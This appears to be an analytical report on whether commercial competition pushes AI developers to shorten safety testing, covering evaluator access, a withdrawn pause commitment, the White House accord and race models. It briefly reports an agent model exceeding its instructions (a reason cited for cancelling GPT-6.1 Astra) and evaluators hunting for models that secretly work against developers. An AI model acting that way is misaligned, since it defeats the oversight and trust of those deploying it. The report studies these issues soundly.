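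In the first half of 2026, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. One covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5. METR published its review of that report on March 12, five weeks after the release. Anthropic let METR see an unredacted version, and METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear. The access was good, but customers who adopted Opus 4.6 in its first month did so before they could read an outside review.

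A second review took longer and was more critical. In May, METR (2026) examined what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By then Anthropic had released at least one newer Opus model, version 4.7. The review could still improve the next report, but it came three months too late to delay the launch that the February report accompanied.

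*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is METR's most heavily redacted report, although it is based on METR's most extensive access. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, arguing that the details would help other developers go faster.

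METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If its rivals have sped up as much, a one-month delay now leaves a developer about as far behind as a two-month delay did in 2025. It is far from certain that they have. Overall progress on Epoch's index has stayed close to 14 points a year, and Mowshowitz thinks there is some chance that Anthropic's own trend changed partly because the company was catching up with OpenAI.

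### A promise to pause, withdrawn

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, with version 3.0. In the earlier version, the company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

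The condition matters because leads in this market are short. On Epoch's index, Anthropic had no lead when it adopted the new policy, and it took the record in June by less than one point. Anthropic may judge its lead by other measures, such as the performance of models it hasn't released, but by any public measure it would rarely have been far enough ahead for the old promise to apply.

Version 3.0 relies more on published risk reports, like the one METR criticised in May. The change concerned pauses in development and didn't permit Anthropic to skip tests before a release. Anthropic still paused some of its training in August, but customers and rivals can't count on a company to pause when it hasn't promised to.

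### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. By early December both companies had begun to do this, and Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI.

Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on September 18, each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no agreement yet on what such evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture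 sells help with AI to other businesses, and it isn't obvious how independent it can be while investing alongside the developer it evaluates.

METR's arrangement is stronger. Since October 15, six of its staff have had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without approval, with limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of how the models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, SecureBio and others carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR is the only group at the highest. The heavily redacted report of November 5 came from an older project, so it isn't a fair test of the new rules, but it shows how much a developer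 may want to remove.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16, the day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The agreements therefore came too late to affect how outsiders tested that model. They concentrate on training and on OpenAI's internal use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each group will do:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers.
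- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test the systems that monitor models.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth group.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators don't get the same access as employees. Apollo's terms support his argument, though their protections are reasonable for a first attempt. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so an evaluator who hears from an employee that a test was rushed might be unable to report it. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential evidence,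 though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions limit its conclusions.

The timing is also awkward for customers, because OpenAI may well be selling a newer flagship by the time Apollo finishes. Four months is longer than any model since GPT-4 has led Epoch's index before being overtaken.

### The White House accord

OpenAI presents its agreements as part of meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and give an independent board committee the power to enforce fixes. Baker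 Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that President Trump called it "morally binding".

Neither law firm mentions a minimum testing period or a duty to postpone a release until an audit is finished. The accord might still lengthen testing if board committees refuse to approve a launch without an auditor's report. It could also have no effect on launch dates if auditors review the companies' controls once a year and don't review individual models.

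At the start of December, the companies had yet to carry out most of the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the signatories agreed on dates on December 3. The companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for internal controls by December 31, 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold the first meeting of each board committee by the same day.

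## Whether fast migration rewards shorter safety testing

The White House accord leaves each company free to decide how long it tests a model before selling it. A company might choose a shorter time because it fears that customers will leave while it waits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. The full argument has four steps:

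1. Business customers move quickly to the best model on sale.
2. A developer therefore loses revenue for every week that its new model is late.
3. Safety testing makes new models weeks late.
4. A developer can therefore earn more by testing less.

Customers move quickly, but mostly to newer models from vendors they already pay. In 2025, Menlo Ventures found that six times as many companies upgraded with their existing vendor as switched vendors. Most work runs on models well below the best available.

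There is less evidence that releasing a model late costs a company revenue. OpenAI kept its share of business customers after it cancelled a flagship model in autumn 2026, though it may have lost some of their spending.

Testing also delays a launch by less time than it takes, because some of it happens while the model is still being developed. Outside experts tested successive versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch. If a developer tests for ten weeks and the final version is ready after eight, dropping every test would bring the launch forward by only two weeks. A developer in a hurry has most to gain by cutting those last two weeks of testing, but they may be the most valuable, because only then can testers examine the model that customers will get.

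Even a real head start raises earnings only if the model doesn't cause expensive problems later. Withdrawing Claude Fable 5 probably cost Anthropic $150 million to $300 million, which roughly indicates what a developer loses when it has to take a model off sale. Longer testing might not have prevented the government order that forced the withdrawal, however.

### What a four-week delay costs

No outsider knows what a week of delay costs OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures in this example are invented and only illustrate what the cost depends on.

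Suppose a vendor earns $40 billion a year, or about $769 million a week, and extra testing delays its new model by four weeks. During the delay, 5% of its customers' spending moves steadily to rivals. The vendor's revenue is then 2.5% lower on average over the four weeks, so by launch it has lost a tenth of a week's revenue.

If the spending returns evenly over the four weeks after launch, the vendor loses another tenth of a week's revenue, for a total of 0.2 weeks' revenue, or about $154 million. If the spending stays away for a year after launch, the vendor loses 5% of 52 weeks' revenue plus the first tenth of a week's revenue, for a total of 2.7 weeks' revenue, or about $2.1 billion.

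The table adds a case in which all the customers who leave do so on the first day of the delay.

| | Spending returns over four weeks | Spending stays away for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave evenly during the delay | $154 million | $2.08 billion |
| Customers leave on the first day | $231 million | $2.15 billion |

A developer loses $77 million more if customers leave at once instead of gradually, and $1.9 billion more if they stay away for a year instead of returning within weeks. The pressure on the developer therefore depends much more on how long its losses last than on how fast its customers leave. If nine-tenths of the spending came back within four weeks and one-tenth stayed away for a year, the developer would lose about $350 million, more than twice what it would lose if all of it returned within four weeks.

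The example overstates the loss by counting revenue rather than profit, since a vendor that processes fewer tokens also spends less on computing. But it understates the loss by leaving out growth. If the vendor would normally have grown by 10% in those four weeks, and a tenth of the new business goes to a rival for a year, the vendor loses roughly another $400 million, even though no existing customer has left. This may be the larger risk in a market where most changes in share have come from new work.

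### Which customers come back

Delaying a release costs a vendor less when customers are upgrading from one of its own older models. A company waiting for the next Claude usually keeps paying for the current one, so Anthropic loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. Many companies can also leave a vendor and return without much trouble. About half of the businesses that pay OpenAI or Anthropic pay both, and Demirer and colleagues point out that aggregators such as OpenRouter lower switching costs further.

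Customers who change models every month can come back the next month, so frequent switching does not necessarily mean that vendors are under strong pressure to release early. A late vendor may have more to fear in a market where customers choose once every three years.

When customers build products around a rival's model, a developer takes longer to win them back. Aubakirova argues that a breakthrough model keeps its first users, but the retention figures behind this argument have other possible explanations. Still, switching is difficult enough that most organisations that had replaced a model needed weeks of extra work, according to the VentureBeat survey.

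The same switching costs also protect a late vendor, because its customers can't easily leave during the delay. But the customers who do leave stay away longer. If high switching costs in the example cut the spending that leaves from 5% to 2.5% but kept it away for a year, the vendor would lose about $1 billion, nearly seven times as much as if 5% left and soon returned. Long contracts have a similar effect. Few customers can leave within four weeks, but one that signs a one-year contract with a rival in that time is gone for the year. Contracts in this market don't seem to be very restrictive, so this is probably a minor problem for now.

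Aubakirova's argument gives developers less reason to rush than it first seems to. She writes that being first to market guarantees nothing unless the model is also the best at solving a pressing problem, and that a middling launch wins no loyal users. A developer that releases an unfinished model two weeks early could therefore lose its chance to win them.

Delaying a release probably costs a developer the most when many customers are choosing their first tool of that kind, as companies did with coding assistants in 2025. If the release is a routine upgrade at an unchanged price, most customer spending probably stays with the developer or soon returns.

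### Models of a race

Economists and philosophers were writing about races between AI developers well before businesses bought language models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster and every team's payoff is zero.

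A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each other team. The number e, which the researchers call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Each extra win is worth the team's safety level times e. But the team also takes on more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with n teams is one case in n. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

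With five teams, μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving enmity doubles the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the risk for the same μ and e in all three versions of the model.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
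|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. When teams know where everyone stands, the leader sets its safety level according to its lead over the runner-up, taking every precaution when the lead is large and fewer when it is narrow. Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then likely to be a very capable team with no need to skip precautions. And when skill matters little relative to risk-taking (low μ) and teams don't much mind a rival winning (low e), it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

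Business software fits some of this well. Every developer can see roughly where it stands from public benchmarks, and leads are narrow. The commercial counterpart of enmity is the business that a late developer never wins back. If customers return easily, a developer that loses one round loses little business, so it has less reason to cut its tests.

A race with a single finish line is a poor model of this competition, because a developer that loses the record in April can regain it in June, and both companies sell their models in the meantime. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, allow for a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead and there is no finish. They expect the incentive to hurry to remain if the gaps between companies are small and being first brings at least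 a moderate advantage. But they concede that being first may bring no advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries they do better than the pioneers.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model in which competition can either speed up or delay releases. First-mover advantages can lead companies to release too early, especially when their technologies are closely correlated, but a company may also wait to learn from its rivals' releases.

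*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also qualifies the finding that information is dangerous. It studies two companies that each decide when to stop advancing a technology that could destroy the profits of both. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they find out only after a very long delay, both may keep going until disaster strikes. Knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safe to stop, whereas in the 2013 model knowing how close a rival is makes a team cut its precautions. But more transparency doesn't always help, because if the companies only partly trust each other, finding out somewhat sooner can make each wait for the other to stop first.

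Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. They also find that above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest.

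Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk from racing to the contest for commercial leadership if racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. That share falls to 44% if the chance is 25%. Both percentages depend on Gan's assumption that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, because Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level explains that choice. Gan also leaves customers' payments during the race out of the laboratories' calculations. So although the model shows how a commercial prize could drive haste, it isn't evidence that business customers provide one.

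People behave somewhat like this in experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. In the fullest statistical analysis, players had about 80% higher odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker.

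The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% didn't change how often people played unsafely, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict it. The players weren't running companies, and their unsafe choices endangered nobody else. The experiment modestly supports the idea that a developer cuts its tests because a rival has cut its own, but it doesn't involve customers.

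### What business buyers mean by safety

Business buyers might instead encourage thorough testing by preferring vendors that do it. According to Askell and colleagues, this should work when both the company and its customers know how safe the product is, and customers prefer safer products enough to pay more for them or refuse the others. Releasing an unsafe product then reduces the company's sales and damages its reputation, and may also lead to lawsuits and stricter regulation.

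AI models only partly meet these conditions. A buyer can test whether a model summarises contracts correctly but can't easily test whether it would help somebody build a weapon, and even the developer may not know. Much of the damage from a severe failure would also fall on people who never bought the model.

The market rewards safety when buyers themselves suffer the harm. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. Bad advice damages the agencies' reputation, so they will pay more for a safer model. The developer may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. If extra training saves the agencies $10 million but the developer can recover only $5 million of that in higher fees, it won't spend $7 million on the training. Tsoy expressly limits the analysis to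 lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

In Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted by Willison, security and safety was the most common reason for moving to a new model, at 46%. This is the best evidence that buyers care about safety at all, but a bank worried about its customers' data could give that answer without any view on how long the developer tested for biological risks. Menlo also asked organisations why they had moved, not whether they would wait a month for a better-tested model.

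Buyers' behavior suggests that few of them would wait. Many adopted GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro before the safety reports came out, and OpenAI's share of business customers held steady through the security incidents of summer 2026. Some customers disliked the safeguards on Fable 5. A limit that prevents misuse can get in the way of a customer's legitimate work, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

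Buyers' interests and public safety overlap most when a model acts on its own. A company that lets an agent work inside its systems doesn't want it to exceed its instructions. OpenAI cited that fault, among others, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so commercial caution could explain the decision, as could concern for the public. No developer is known to have cancelled a launch over a danger that its customers would never have noticed.

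A second invented example shows how far a developer's interest can differ from society's. Suppose four more weeks of testing would cost a developer $154 million in lost sales, and a serious failure would cost it $2 billion. The testing pays for itself if it lowers the chance of failure by at least 7.7 percentage points. If the failure would also do $20 billion of damage to people outside the company, a reduction of less than one point can make the testing worthwhile for society. Most of the $154 million isn't a loss to society, because a rival earns it instead. If the delay would cost the developer $2.1 billion in sales, the testing could never pay for itself, since avoiding the failure saves the developer only $2 billion.

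### Other reasons to hurry

Developers could hurry even if no business changed vendor. OpenAI's "code red" and its hurried launch of GPT-4o both concerned ChatGPT, which is mainly a consumer product.

Investors may matter more than either group of customers. If releasing a flagship model late lowered OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation by 1%, its owners would lose $12.5 billion on paper, six times the larger loss in the delay example. This pressure overlaps with pressure from customers, since investors would presumably value the company less partly because they expected customers to leave. But investors can overestimate that risk, because some of them take a short benchmark lead as a sign that customers will soon switch. A chief executive who has to reassure those investors has a reason to hurry even if the customers would have stayed.

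*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers who fear that coming second threatens their existence systematically undervalue the option to wait. If so, developers who believe customers leave quickly could shorten testing even if that belief is wrong.

Prestige could explain why companies compete for benchmark records with models that few businesses use, such as GPT-5 Pro. Prestige may also have some commercial value, by attracting researchers and helping to sell the companies' cheaper models.

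National rivalry can push governments as well as companies to move faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes countries that hesitate to adopt safety measures because they doubt that other countries will adopt them too. But national security concerns can also delay a model, as they did with Fable 5.

Developers' records of testing times could help separate these causes. If business customers are the main reason for haste, developers should hurry most with the mid-priced models that earn most of their revenue. If they hurry most with flagships, investors and prestige are more likely reasons. Nobody has published testing times for enough models to make the comparison. The two best-documented cases of haste, GPT-4o and o3, don't show which cause was responsible, because OpenAI sold both models to businesses and consumers, and both raised its standing.

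### Taking away the gain from haste

Several company leaders have said they would slow down if their rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying so in January 2026. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

A common minimum testing period is a more limited proposal. Suppose two developers finish equally good models on the same day, and one tests for six weeks while the other tests for two. The careful developer launches four weeks late and bears the losses in the first example. If both have to test for six weeks, they launch together and neither gains an advantage. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces together have raised the lowest standard a company can get away with.

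The rule would have to specify when the six weeks begin. If the period restarts whenever the developer changes the model, a developer that finds a fault in week five has a reason not to fix it. If it doesn't restart, the developer could spend the six weeks testing an early version and then sell a different one. Leading developers now release something every few weeks, so regulators would also have to decide which updates count as new models. And a developer could comply by waiting six weeks and doing very little testing. A minimum set of tests on the final version would deal with this better than a minimum number of days, although developers could then compete to finish the tests quickly.

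A testing period that applies to only some developers would leave much of the pressure in place. Gan estimates that if one of three laboratories slowed its research to the ideal pace, the other two would slow only part of the way, and risk would fall 27% as much as under a common rule. That figure concerns research speed and depends on the assumptions of Gan's model, but the same problem arises with testing. If American developers waited six weeks and Moonshot didn't, customers could move to Moonshot's Kimi in the meantime. This objection is more serious than it was in 2024 because use of Chinese models is rising fast, though American businesses still spend little on them.

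A minimum testing period also wouldn't stop companies from racing to finish training first. Gan makes this criticism of the White House accord, whose audits leave each laboratory with as much to gain from speed as before. Longer testing could even make it harder for companies to hold back on research. In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), rivals see a company's progress only when it deploys its models. The longer rivals take to see that progress, the larger the lead the company can build in secret, and the more tempted it is to break an agreement to go slowly. Mandatory testing would lengthen this delay unless developers also told outside evaluators or the government what their unreleased models can do.

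Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree on when to sell their products may be breaking it. Askell and colleagues distinguish agreements that deprive the public of something useful, such as lower prices, from agreements that prevent harm to outsiders. According to Gan, the US Department of Justice's guidance allows for this distinction, because the department judges qualifying joint standards on their effects instead of banning them outright. Companies would be on safer legal ground if a law set the waiting period. But critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh worry that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. Relative to its size, a start-up with one product and little cash loses more from a six-week wait than OpenAI does.

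Other remedies change the developer's costs. Liability would make it pay for harm to outsiders, but no company can pay for more damage than its assets and insurance cover, so liability has less effect where the danger is greatest. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level raises investment in safety, but that a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also list mergers as a remedy, since fewer companies would race less. Mergers would probably raise prices for customers.

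A developer can also lose less by waiting if it offers customers cheaper new models in the meantime, as OpenAI did while it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It can do this on its own, without other parties' agreement. If the developer also published its testing dates, buyers who care about testing could consider them when choosing a vendor.
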